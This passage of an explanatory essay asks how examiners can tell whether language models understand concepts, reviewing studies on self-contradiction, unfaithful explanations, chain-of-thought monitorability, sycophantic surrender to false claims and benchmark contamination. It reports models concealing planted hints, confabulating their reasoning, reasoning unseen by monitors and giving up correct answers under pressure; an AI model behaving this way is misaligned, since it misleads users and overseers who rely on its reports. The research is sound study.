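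The two tests also rank the models' understanding differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o contradicted themselves most often about their own examples, but were among the three best models on the automated test. o3-mini hardly ever contradicted itself about its examples, yet gave the wrong grade about a third of the time. If both tests measured a single quality called understanding, the rankings should have been more alike.

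### What a longer tutorial would add

Asking for a single definition is a very short test. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might not believe a student understood the quadratic formula until they had used it a few times. They therefore simulated larger keystone sets, made up of the definition and some classification questions. If a model got all of these right, they checked whether it would also get 10 more classification questions right. Adding questions to the keystone set helped only modestly.

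We would expect this if a model's errors are scattered. Suppose a model classifies examples with 95% accuracy for half the concepts and 70% for the other half, and its errors are independent. It then has a 31% chance of answering 10 questions in a row correctly on a randomly chosen concept. If the examiner first asks five questions about each concept and keeps only those where the model got all five right, the chance of getting the next 10 right rises to 50%, because this removes most of the weak concepts. With 10 preliminary questions, it rises to 57%. It stays below 60% however many preliminary questions the examiner asks, because the model still gets an average of one answer in 20 wrong on the strong concepts.

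A few well-chosen answers from a person can rule out every likely misunderstanding, but each extra answer from a model like this one only improves the examiner's estimate of how often the model is right. A longer tutorial is still useful because it provides a larger sample of answers, but the examiner needs the hundreds or thousands of questions that Leyton-Brown and Shoham calculated.

The simulation is only a rough guide to real tutorials, though. The benchmark had about 10 classification examples for each concept, too few to supply both a keystone set and 10 fresh questions, so the result depends on simulated answers. Requiring ten correct answers in a row is also demanding, since a candidate with 90% accuracy would manage it only 35% of the time. And the extra questions were all of one kind, whereas a tutor who heard a model define a haiku could ask it to write one, count the syllables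 aloud and then repair a faulty line.

### Would people pass?

The study's largest gap is that no people took the tests. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they chose these examples for that purpose. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students memorise definitions and problem types all the time, and that nobody has shown any given keystone set to be sufficient even for people. Its author still suspects that people would make fewer mistakes than the models did. The post also objects, with some justification, that doubling makes the figures look worse. But its corrected table also halves the rates for generating and editing, which makes those results look twice as good as they were.

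Research on students supports the objection about definitions. Many studies in mathematics have found that the definition of a function students give differs considerably from the idea of a function they use. Zamary, Rawson and Dunlosky (2016), in *How accurately can students evaluate the quality of self-generated examples*, asked students to invent examples of concepts from social psychology and then judge them. The students were overconfident, especially about examples that were entirely wrong, which they gave full credit more often than no credit. Showing them the full definition while they judged did not help.

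So a correct definition is weak evidence of understanding in people too, and a student who can recite one may be in much the same position as the seven models. A tutor who heard a perfect definition of the sunk cost fallacy would surely ask for an example.

But the students stood by their bad examples, as one would expect of people with a stable misunderstanding, while the models sometimes rejected examples they had just written. A tutor can correct a student with a stable misunderstanding and predict what else that student will get wrong. A model's answers are much harder to predict if they may change when it is asked again.

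A model may also fail to use a concept for reasons other than misunderstanding it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares the problem to chess, where many people know the rules but few can play several moves ahead in their heads. People can use a board or paper to keep track, and a fair test of a model might have to allow it something similar.

### Do models make students' mistakes?

Whether keystone questions work on models depends on how models go wrong, which researchers can study with multiple-choice tests. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at questions with three wrong options each, so random errors would match the students' most common wrong choice about 33% of the time. When the smallest model in the study answered incorrectly, it picked that choice 51.6% of the time, and the largest did so 59.3% of the time. The models' mistakes therefore resembled the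 students' to some extent. This is encouraging for an examiner using questions designed for people, but at least four wrong answers in 10 were not the one a tutor would have expected.

These models may also have read about students' misconceptions online. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) by using a new inventory of 21 physics questions that had never appeared on the internet. They asked GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each question 30 times, and compared the answers with those of 267 first-year physics students. The students averaged 62%, GPT-5.2 73%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and Gemini 3 Flash 97%. GPT-5.2 reached about 85% when it could reason at length before answering.

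The averages hide large differences between the students and the model on individual questions. About 84% of the students correctly answered a question about adding velocities, but GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode off, misread the drawing and chose the same wrong option all 30 times. On another question, it was wrong in 97% of its attempts until the researchers replaced "comoving" in the English translation with "attached". The students, who took the test in Italian, had found that question easy.

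Tufino and colleagues emphasise that each model's errors tended to fall on one wrong option, while the students' errors were spread over several. This comparison shows less than it seems to, because 30 attempts by one model are more like one student sitting the test 30 times than like 30 students. One student would probably repeat the same mistake too.

The failures on easy questions matter more for a tutor. If a student can answer a question about an orbiting spacecraft, a tutor will normally skip the one about adding velocities, because students who can answer the harder question can nearly always answer the easier one. GPT-5.2 answered the questions on orbital motion almost perfectly but failed the easier one completely. An examiner who skips the easy questions with a model may therefore miss the ones it would get wrong.

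### Newer models

The rates in the 2025 study are out of date, since they describe models from 2024 and early 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun of the full benchmark on current models. The strongest models of late 2026 can apply at least some concepts very reliably, since a computer-checked proof of a new theorem requires the correct use of definitions at every step. But a model may apply concepts much less reliably in a casual answer about rhyme than in a long proof.

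The closest thing to a follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested how well 10 models agree with themselves. The newest were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all now about a year old. The models accepted their own valid examples of a concept 94% of the time and rejected their own invalid ones 83% of the time. This is close to the 11% disagreement in the earlier study, but models may still have improved, because the later test used other concepts and asked for unusual examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself more than any other model in 2025, yet came close to perfect agreement on several of the new tests. These rates evidently depend heavily on the choice of concepts and instructions.

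Models did much worse on other tests in the later study. In one, a model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that none of the original options was correct, add "none of the above" as an option, and answer the new question. The models chose "none of the above" only about half the time. In another, a model had to give a correct answer with an incomplete reason and then say whether the reason was incomplete. It recognised the gap 46% of the time, slightly less than chance. As in 2025, a model can judge correctly and still fail such tests, because the question it wrote was poor or the reason it gave was more complete than intended.

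Mancoridis and Hitzig also compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical benchmark. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on it. The pattern across models may not hold for others, because the study included so few and one of the 12 consistency tests accounted for much of the effect. Even so, it gives examiners reason not to rely too heavily on consistency as a sign that a model is right.

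Several studies from 2026 still show a gap between stating and using knowledge in at least some models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models have a good knowledge of the field's terms but often overlook missing parts of a definition or reject a correct one. In *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026), models advised on competition between sellers who choose where to locate. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, described the right strategy in roughly 30% of cases but carried it out in only one of 135. The newer GPT-5-mini did better. Under one set of instructions, it described and carried out the right strategy equally often, in 25.9% of cases. The paper's table still records a gap of 14.8%, presumably because the model did not always do both in the same case.

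Models can be much worse at using a fact than at stating it. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested models on stories about what people know and believe. On one benchmark, they were 21 to 72 percentage points less accurate when they had to use such a fact to predict or judge someone's behaviour than when they only had to state it. Extra help in the prompt or further training recovered some of the lost accuracy.

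A tutor can use help of this kind to find out what is missing. A model may lack an ability, or it may have the ability but not use it until something in the question prompts it to. In *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, questions at every level need the same knowledge, but those at higher levels take more work to apply it. When given that knowledge, seven of the eight models answered at least 83% of the middle-level questions correctly. At the hardest level, accuracy with the same help ranged from 63% to 94%, and adding a statement about how to apply the knowledge raised it by 3 to 15 points.

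When a model defines a haiku and then writes one with an eight-syllable line, an examiner can similarly ask it to check each line against its own definition. If the model corrects the line, it probably made a slip or didn't apply the definition the first time. If it repeats the definition and leaves the line unchanged, it is much more likely to have only memorised the definition.

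## What a model's explanations and changes of mind show

A model that corrects its haiku when an examiner asks it to check the lines may have noticed an extra syllable. But it may also have taken the request as a hint that something was wrong, in which case it might have "corrected" a good line too. Tutors constantly face this ambiguity because the two questions they ask most are "why?" and "are you sure?", which they use to learn a candidate's reasons and whether the candidate will stand by them. A language model can answer both fluently whether or not it has any reasons.

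### An explanation can be a report or a demonstration

Suppose a candidate says that 36 + 59 is 95, and the tutor asks why. The candidate replies that 6 and 9 make 15, so you write the 5 and carry the 1, and then 3, 5 and 1 make 9. The tutor can read this as a report of how the candidate got the answer, which is true only if the candidate carried the 1. The tutor can also read it as a demonstration that the candidate can justify the answer, which succeeds if the steps are sound and lead to 95, however the candidate first got there.

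Claude's explanations of its own arithmetic would earn a schoolchild full marks, but they seem to misdescribe how Claude reached the answer. In 2025 Anthropic published research that tried to trace the steps inside the model. According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic’s Claude Thinks*, a newsletter's summary of that research, Claude describes carrying the 1 when someone asks how it did a sum, but actually reaches the total through approximate calculations that run in parallel. ByteByteGo suggests that Claude learnt to explain sums from text in which people describe the schoolbook method, and learnt to do them through a separate process.

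Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches what produced the answer. Most of their work on faithfulness concerns safety, because people who monitor a model for deception need to know its real reasons. A tutor may not need to know the real reasons, but should know how often a model's stated reasons match them before relying on what it states.

### Planting a reason and looking for it in the explanation

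Since the real cause of an answer is usually hidden, researchers often plant one. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply. Anyone can download these models, and they come from nine developers, including DeepSeek, OpenAI and ByteDance. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. There were 498, some from MMLU and the rest from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.
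2. The model answers the same question again, with a hint that favours a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint says that a Stanford professor believes this option is right. Another says that the model itself chose it in an earlier conversation, and another that it comes from a stolen answer key.
3. If the model switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as the cause.
4. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads the working and judges whether it acknowledges that the answer depended on the hint.

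The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was only weakly related to model size. The models acknowledged the stolen answer key most often, at 79.4%. They less often acknowledged the two influences a tutor is most likely to exert by accident, which were the professor's opinion (53.9%) and the model's own supposed earlier answer (35.5%).

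The rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young also scored the working by searching it for telltale phrases and passing unclear cases to a panel of three other models. That method put the acknowledgement rate for the professor's opinion at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. A phrase search would count a model that mentions the professor and then claims to have decided on other grounds, but a judge looking for dependence on the hint might not.

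Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the hint, since any change in wording might change a model's answer when two options were almost equally likely. When Young only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, 186 answers switched to it. A similar number of accidental switches would make up more than a quarter of the 650 cases with the supposed earlier answer, but only about 6% of the 3,232 with the stolen key. The 35.5% is therefore probably too low.

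A tutor normally sees only a model's reply, not the working behind it. Young searched both for hint-related words and found them in about 87.5% of the workings but only 28.6% of the replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint in 93% of its workings but none of its replies. Young infers that the models suppress what they know, but a reply to a multiple-choice question may simply be short and leave out most of the working, including the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence that the working can mislead too. Researchers who examined models' internal activity found that some had settled on an answer early but kept writing out reasoning as if they were still deciding.

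These results are discouraging for anyone who needs true reports of why a model chose its answer. They matter less to a tutor who knows the subject. Every hint pointed to a wrong option, and an argument for a wrong answer must contain a mistake, which the tutor can find without knowing about the professor's recommendation. And a model that says it chose an option because a professor recommended it has given a faithful report but has shown no understanding of the question.

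### Predicting the next answer

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested explanations in a way closer to how a tutor uses them. If a model's stated reasons are its real ones, a listener should be able to use them to predict its answer in a slightly different case. In their experiment, a model makes a yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains it. A second model then sees a similar patient and predicts the first model's answer, once without the explanation and once with it.

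The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the score is 0.1/0.3, or a third. A score of 0 means the explanation was no help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues used five predictors to test 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores between 11% and 37%, which corresponds to a gain in accuracy of about 4 to 11 percentage points. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them.

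The scores varied by subject, from 43% for judgements about diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that because the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. A tutor who heard this principle and then asked about the swapped case would have discovered that GPT-5.2 was not following it.

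Models also answer inconsistently, which limits how well anyone can predict them, but this accounts for less than half of the shortfall. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor with perfect knowledge of the usual answers of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from Alibaba, would score 78%, compared with 36% for the model's explanations.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether models have special knowledge of themselves by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family, such as Gemini 3 or Claude 4.5, that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored between 1.7 and 4.3 points higher. For OpenAI's models, the scores were 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. This is reasonable evidence of some self-knowledge, since the advantage held even when the replacement came from a stronger model. But the replacements, written by models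 that had seen only the question and the answer, still had about nine-tenths of the predictive value, so most of the usefulness of these explanations comes from a good guess at why anyone would give that answer.

### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson came to a similar view of people in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when the experimenters suggested it.

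Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who heard an experiment described tended to explain the participants' behaviour much as the participants did. They concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their behaviour and instead explain it using shared ideas about what would plausibly cause it. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one. Psychologists call a sincere but invented explanation a confabulation. The term fits Claude's explanation about carrying the 1 fairly well, although nobody knows whether "sincere" means anything when applied to a model.

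The comparison has limits, because the shoppers were explaining a preference that had no good reason behind it, whereas a student who has spent ten minutes on a geometry problem can usually say which theorem they tried first. But tutors have for centuries questioned people who make up explanations without realising it, so tutorials can evidently work without perfectly accurate reports.

### Reasoning that nobody writes down

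As models improve, their written working may become a poorer guide to their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how OpenAI's methods of building and training models affect their ability to solve problems without writing out any reasoning and their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. They found that models with lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, could solve more problems without written reasoning. Some changes to a model's internal design had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the written reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the two abilities are imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but they expect monitoring to become harder as models become more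 intelligent.

The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) gathers further evidence that models that predict text better also do more unwritten reasoning. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) appears to conflict with this, since it reports that larger models follow their written steps more. The findings could both be true, just as a strong mathematician can do more in her head than a weak one and is also more likely to reach the conclusion that her written steps support.

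An examiner can now tell less from a bare answer about how the model got it. When an early chatbot instantly answered a hard problem with no working, recall was a natural explanation, but a current model may have worked out the answer without showing its reasoning. If the examiner then asks for the working, the model may well produce a new derivation of an answer it already has.

### Which reading a tutor needs

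A tutor who asks why the water level stays the same when an ice cube melts wants an explanation of floating bodies, not an account of how the student reached the answer. The student only needs to show that they can justify it. So it doesn't matter if a candidate recalled "12 minutes" for the two taps and worked out the derivation afterwards.

However, a tutor should check that the steps of a demonstration lead to the answer, unlike those of the model that derived b² = 32 and then gave b as 4. An explanation can be memorised too, so the tutor should follow it with a changed case. Mayne and colleagues' experiment is a large-scale version of this check, since it tests whether the model's next answer fits the reasons it has just given.

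An examiner can take Leyton-Brown and Shoham's shortcut, and skip the questions that an explained procedure would answer, only if the candidate really uses that procedure. Claude explains carrying well but apparently doesn't use it to add, and its actual method might fail on long numbers where carrying would succeed. An examiner who skipped the addition questions because of the explanation could therefore miss those failures. The examiner should either ask the questions or have other evidence that the explanation predicts the answers.

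Asking "why?" may also change what the tutor is trying to measure. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, cites experiments in which asking for an explanation made a model's answers worse. It also notes that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question again. A tutor can allow for both problems by getting the answer before asking for the reason, and by repeating the question in separate conversations.

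### Koralus and the blue physicists

Asking "Are you sure?" tests what happens to an answer when the questioner casts doubt on it. Philipp Koralus, who conducts admissions interviews at Oxford, has built a theory of reasoning around this. In *Why AI still isn't getting into Oxford*, he argues that thinking well means seeking "erotetic equilibrium" (from the Greek for "question"), in which a judgement "would not be undermined by seriously taking on board further questions". On this view, an interviewer should care less about what a candidate says at any moment than about whether the conversation is moving towards a judgement that will last.

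Koralus gives applicants two premises, that most cats are physicists and that most cats are blue, and asks whether it follows that some cats must be both. Many very clever applicants say it doesn't. Koralus then asks them to imagine 100 cats and say how many must be blue if most are, and how many must be physicists.

The answer to each question is at least 51. If 51 cats are blue, only 49 are not. The 51 physicists can't all be among those 49, so at least two of them must be blue (51 + 51 − 100 = 2). The same reasoning works for any number of cats, because two groups that each contain more than half must overlap. Koralus reports that nearly all the applicants who get the argument wrong change their minds under this questioning, and that most begin to smile after the first question about the 100 cats.

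The applicants' first judgement was unstable "by their own lights", as Koralus puts it. He asked a question whose answer they could work out without being told anything new about cats or logic, and that answer conflicted with what they had said.

Koralus first tried such an interview on ChatGPT in December 2022, just after its release. It did better than the average applicant on various topics but worse on basic logic. In 2023 Koralus and his student Vincent Wang-Maścianica gave GPT-4 61 reasoning tasks that people are known to get wrong. It was better than earlier models at the sort of judgement people are good at, but it also made more of the mistakes people make. By 2024, two of the three best-known chatbots were particularly bad at the problem of the cats, and the third was "easy to push around" on a problem of similar length. Koralus could often get a chatbot to change its mind about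 an argument, and then change it back, by asking irrelevant questions. He also mentions a car dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a $58,000 car for $1 after a customer persisted.

Koralus gave no transcripts or counts for these observations, and the models he questioned are several generations old. Models that can prove new theorems would surely solve the cat puzzle, which has also been online long enough to be in their training data. The contrast he drew is still useful, because the applicants changed their minds when they saw a reason to, while the chatbots changed their answers without one.

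However, stability alone would be a poor test. A candidate that answers "12 minutes" to every question about baths, regardless of how the taps are set, is perfectly stable. Koralus's definition excludes this candidate because it hasn't seriously considered the questions, but an examiner can only infer this from which answers the candidate changes.

### Four outcomes of a challenge

When challenged, a candidate can keep a right answer, give up a right answer, correct a wrong answer or persist in a wrong answer. A candidate that understands nothing about the problem could produce any one of these outcomes.

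Suppose that four candidates each answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. The examiner then asks "are you sure?" after every answer.

| Candidate's habit | Right kept | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong kept | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes an answer | 70 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| Always changes an answer | 0 | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Changes half of its answers at random | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 | 50 |
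| Works the problem out again | 66 | 4 | 21 | 9 | 87 |

The useful measure is the share of wrong answers that a candidate corrects minus the share of right answers that it gives up. This is 64 points (70% − 6%) for the candidate that works the problem out again, and zero for each of the other three. An examiner who challenged only wrong answers would instead pick the candidate that always changes its answer, since it corrects every mistake, and one who challenged only right answers would pick the candidate that never changes.

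Yes-or-no questions make correction look easier than it is, because a candidate that gives up the wrong answer is left with the right one. In the problem of the cats, an applicant who merely noticed a doubtful tone in Koralus's voice could switch from "no" to "yes" and be right. Koralus avoided this by asking for numbers, so that the applicants had to give the reason as well as the verdict. He could also have tried an argument that fails, in which exactly half the cats are physicists and exactly half are blue. An applicant who had simply learnt to say "yes" to blue physicists would get this wrong, because the two halves need not overlap.

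Examiners also have to challenge right answers as often as wrong ones, which most tutors probably don't. Suppose a tutor asks "are you sure?" after 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If a student gets 70 of 100 questions right, the tutor will challenge 14 right answers and 24 wrong ones. A challenged answer is then wrong 63% of the time, so it would be sensible for a student with no other information to change it. A model trained on millions of human conversations may have learned the same association. Changing its answer would then be a reasonable inference from how tutors behave, but it wouldn't show whether the model understood the problem.

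### Right answers under pressure

Giving up a correct answer because of social pressure rather than a reason is a form of sycophancy. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical questions, using five models whose weights anyone can download. They took 500 questions with verified answers from US government health websites and had another model write a plausible false claim contradicting each answer. A physician checked the claims.

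In half of the experiment, the false claim came with the original question. In the other half, the model answered first and the user then challenged it with the false claim. Ping and colleagues kept only the challenges where the model's first answer was correct. They also varied who the user claimed to be (a layperson, nurse, medical student or physician), whether the user cited invented evidence, and whether the model's instructions contained the verified answer. With repetitions, this came to 1.2 million trials. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model sided with the false claim.

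| Model | Claim made with the question | Claim made after a correct answer | The same, with the verified answer in the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 0.15 | 2.69 | 2.02 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 4.37 | 8.64 | 8.20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.84 | 9.45 | 9.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B | 4.50 | 14.12 | 11.96 |
| All five | 2.53 | 6.99 | 6.30 |

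The models agreed with false claims nearly three times as often when the claim followed their own correct answer. This is surprising, because the trials with a challenge included only questions that the model had just answered correctly. But the two percentages measure slightly different things, since one counts wrong answers that match the claim and the other counts cases where the model abandoned a right answer. Ping and colleagues also note that an earlier experiment with questions from the same collection found the opposite pattern, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere.

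Even at the highest of these rates, the model kept its correct answer about six times out of seven. Models are much easier to sway in other settings. In Young's experiment, the remark about the Stanford professor moved the model to the wrong option in about a third of all runs. Those questions were often harder, and the model only had to choose a different letter.

Ping and colleagues' design covers two of the four outcomes. It can't show whether GPT-OSS-120B, which almost never gave way, would also have failed to correct a mistake. That model also graded the whole experiment, including its own answers, although its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human raters. In Kim and colleagues' interviews, hints followed wrong answers, so they can't show whether a model would have kept a right answer when challenged. An experiment that covered all four outcomes would put true and false objections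 to the same models, after both right and wrong answers.

### Ignorance or a habit of agreeing?

A student who abandons a correct answer at the first sign of doubt has often guessed it, or memorised it without the reasons that would help to defend it. If models backed down for the same reason, asking "are you sure?" would be a very good test for memorisation. The medical results partly support this explanation. The models backed down most often on questions about how common diseases are and who is at risk (16.6% overall, against 1.8% to 5.5% for other kinds of question). A candidate has to remember how many people have a disease, but can defend a diagnosis by reasoning from the symptoms. A false number may also be harder to recognise than a false account of a disease.

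Other results suggest that models also give way out of a habit of agreeing. Even with the verified answer in their instructions, they gave way 6.3% of the time, compared with 7.8% without it, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation. The raw figures understate how much the answer helped, probably because it also let the models get harder questions right the first time, which brought those questions into the sample. After adjusting for differences between questions and between models, Ping and colleagues found that the odds of giving way were 2.3 times as high without the verified answer.

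How often the models gave way also depended on who was speaking. They gave way to physicians 9.0% of the time and to laypeople 5.1%. Some deference to physicians is reasonable, because their opinions are evidence about medicine. But the models also gave way to medical students more often than to nurses (8.2% compared with 5.8%), and it is hard to see a good reason to trust a student more than a qualified nurse.

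Citing fake sources made the models more likely to accept a claim that came with the question, but less likely to accept one that followed their own answer. In the second case, the models gave in 8.7% of the time to a bare assertion, 6.6% when the user cited one fake article and 5.7% when the user cited a fake consensus of experts. A candidate that weighed reasons should not find a claim more convincing when it comes without support. Ping and colleagues suggest that a citation gives the model something specific to examine, and the two models whose working they analysed did devote more of it to assessing the user's claim.

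In the same workings, the models rarely gave way when they wrote little about their own answer. When more than 40% of the sentences were about their answer rather than the medicine, they gave way about 77% of the time. This resembles a nervous student who stops thinking about the problem and starts wondering what they did wrong. However, Ping and colleagues warn that the working may not reflect what produced the reply, and a model that was already going to give way might write more about its own mistakes for that reason.

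A model's habit of agreeing with its questioner may come from training. People who score a model's replies may give higher marks to those that agree with them, and Ping and colleagues cite research suggesting that training a model to be warmer makes it more sycophantic. Developers can also train models to withstand criticism, so keeping to an answer may be a trained habit too.

An examiner can often find out which explanation applies by questioning the model further after it gives way. Suppose a model correctly says that two taps fill the bath in 12 minutes, and the examiner insists that the answer is 25, the average of the taps' separate times of 20 and 30 minutes. If the model agrees, the examiner can ask how two open taps could take longer than the faster one alone. A model that then withdraws its agreement and explains why the answer must be less than 20 understood the problem all along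 and gave way out of habit. A model that invents a reason for 25 probably never understood it, or is still deferring to the examiner. To find out which, the examiner can start a new conversation, present "25 minutes" as another student's answer and ask the model to mark it. If the model finds the mistake when nobody is defending it, the examiner can credit it with understanding the problem, but a user who is confidently wrong about the bath still can't rely on it for a correction.

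## What changes when a model has been trained on the questioning itself

The fourth premise of the argument for questioning is that nobody has prepared the candidate for the questioning itself. This was never quite true of students, and it is probably less true of language models, whose training text must include many interviews, tutorials and explanations. Developers can also prepare a model deliberately, since they can read the same advice as examiners. If examiners start wrongly insisting that two taps take 25 minutes to fill a bath, and then present the mistake as another student's, a developer can train a model on thousands of conversations in which a candidate handles both situations well. This matters only if training in the format can get a candidate through a tutorial without understanding the problem.

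### What a model can learn from transcripts

Suppose a developer trains a model on transcripts of tutorials about filling a bath. In each one, the tutor asks how long taps that take 20 and 30 minutes alone would take together, why their rates can be added, and how long the bath would take to fill with the drain open, if the drain empties a full bath in 60 minutes. The student answers 12 minutes, explains why the rates add, and then answers 15 minutes. The model could learn these particular follow-ups and their answers, the manner of a good answer (restating the question, adding a qualification, appearing to think again), or how rates work.

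An examiner could try to find out which by asking about a drain that empties a full bath in 12 minutes. The taps together also take 12 minutes to fill the bath, so the water would leave as fast as it arrived and the bath would never fill.

A model that had learnt only the follow-ups would probably say "15 minutes" again, perhaps with the explanation for the slower drain. This is still ordinary memorisation, and asking a question that is not in the transcripts exposes it.

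A model that had learnt the manner would be harder to catch. It might say that the drain works against the taps, point out that this assumes a steady flow, and conclude that the bath will take somewhat longer to fill, perhaps 18 minutes. Asked if it was sure, it might thank the examiner, admit that it had underestimated the drain, and say 24 minutes. Everything except the numbers would earn credit in a tutorial. The manner would also work for a question about contract law or the causes of a war, where the examiner has no single number to check.

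A model that had learnt how rates work would say that the bath never fills, and could also say how slow the drain must be for the bath to fill within the hour. It would have used the transcripts as a student uses worked examples, and would deserve to pass. Practice on past tutorials therefore spoils the test only when the model learns the follow-up questions or the manner of answering without learning the subject. Real training probably teaches some of all three.

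### Eighty conversations with a fixed second question

MT-Bench is a set of 80 short conversations, each with an opening request and a follow-up that its designers wrote in advance. A grader model marks the replies out of 10. Yu and colleagues, in whose interviews models that had memorised a science test scored low, used MT-Bench in a separate experiment. They trained Llama 2 7B to converse, then trained it further on the MT-Bench questions with GPT-4's replies, and tested it before and after this second round of training.

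| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 3.96 | 5.75 |
| Science benchmark, ARC-Challenge (%) | 52.35 | 52.25 |
| Interview score | 62.60 | 57.46 |

The model initially scored below all seven chat models in the paper's main comparison. After training on 80 examples, it scored above two of them and about half a point below Meta's own chat version of the same model. It knew no more science than before and did no better in an interview. A follow-up question doesn't guard against memorisation if the model can see it in advance.

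GPT-4 wrote the reference answers used in training and also graded the test, so the model was learning to write what its grader would have written. If it had picked up GPT-4's general manner, its interview score should also have risen, because GPT-4 graded the interview too, partly on manner. Instead, the score fell by 5 points. That fall may be partly chance, since the clean models in the paper's two contamination experiments scored 66.3 and 62.6 despite apparently being trained the same way. It is safer to conclude that the 80 examples taught the model to answer those 80 questions but not how to handle an interview.

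A developer who wanted to teach the manner would use far more than 80 conversations. Extensive training in conversation may partly explain why Meta's chat version did so well in the earlier interviews, but its scores cannot show how much of its lead came from manner.

This kind of contamination can be accidental. Yu and colleagues mention a published collection of training conversations that drew on MT-Bench's data. Anyone who trained a chatbot on that collection would have prepared it for the test, perhaps without knowing.

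### Learning to think again

Of the habits that suggest understanding, reconsidering an answer is the one examiners are most likely to trust. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, a theoretical paper from 2026, treats producing an answer and deciding whether to keep it as separate abilities. Among other findings, it tries to explain why fine-tuning a model on worked answers full of reflection makes its first answers more accurate without giving it a real ability to correct itself. Such a model may well write "let me check that" because the texts it imitated did, and then repeat its earlier answer.

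Reinforcement learning can do more. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained two small models from Alibaba, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, to respond well to a critic. The training repeats the following steps:

1. The model answers a science question.
2. A critic replies with a stock remark that disputes the answer, supports it or neutrally asks the model to check its reasoning. The program chooses among these at random, so the critic's tone is no guide to whether the answer is right.
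3. The model answers again.
4. A judge marks both answers, and the program gives the pair a score: 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for remaining wrong and −1 for giving up a right one.
5. The program compares several attempts at the same question and makes the higher-scoring kinds of second answer more likely.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues then tested the models on multiple-choice questions from chemistry, biology and earth science. The table gives averages over the three subjects. The paper reports corrections and surrenders as percentages of all questions. The two middle columns convert corrections into a share of the initially wrong answers, and surrenders into a share of the initially right ones.

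| | Right at first | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers given up | Right after criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 39.2% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 38.1% |
| 4B, after training | 37.9% | 30.8% | 14.6% | 51.5% |
| 9B, before training | 45.3% | 5.1% | 5.9% | 45.4% |
| 9B, after training | 46.6% | 25.4% | 9.8% | 55.6% |

The models' first answers hardly changed, so they had not learnt much science, but their responses to criticism changed a great deal. The trained models corrected wrong answers at more than twice the rate at which they abandoned right ones. Random switching would not produce this result. On a question with four options, a model that blindly abandons a wrong answer will land on the right one only a third of the time, while every right answer it abandons becomes wrong. It would therefore correct wrong answers at about a third of the rate at which it abandoned right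 ones.

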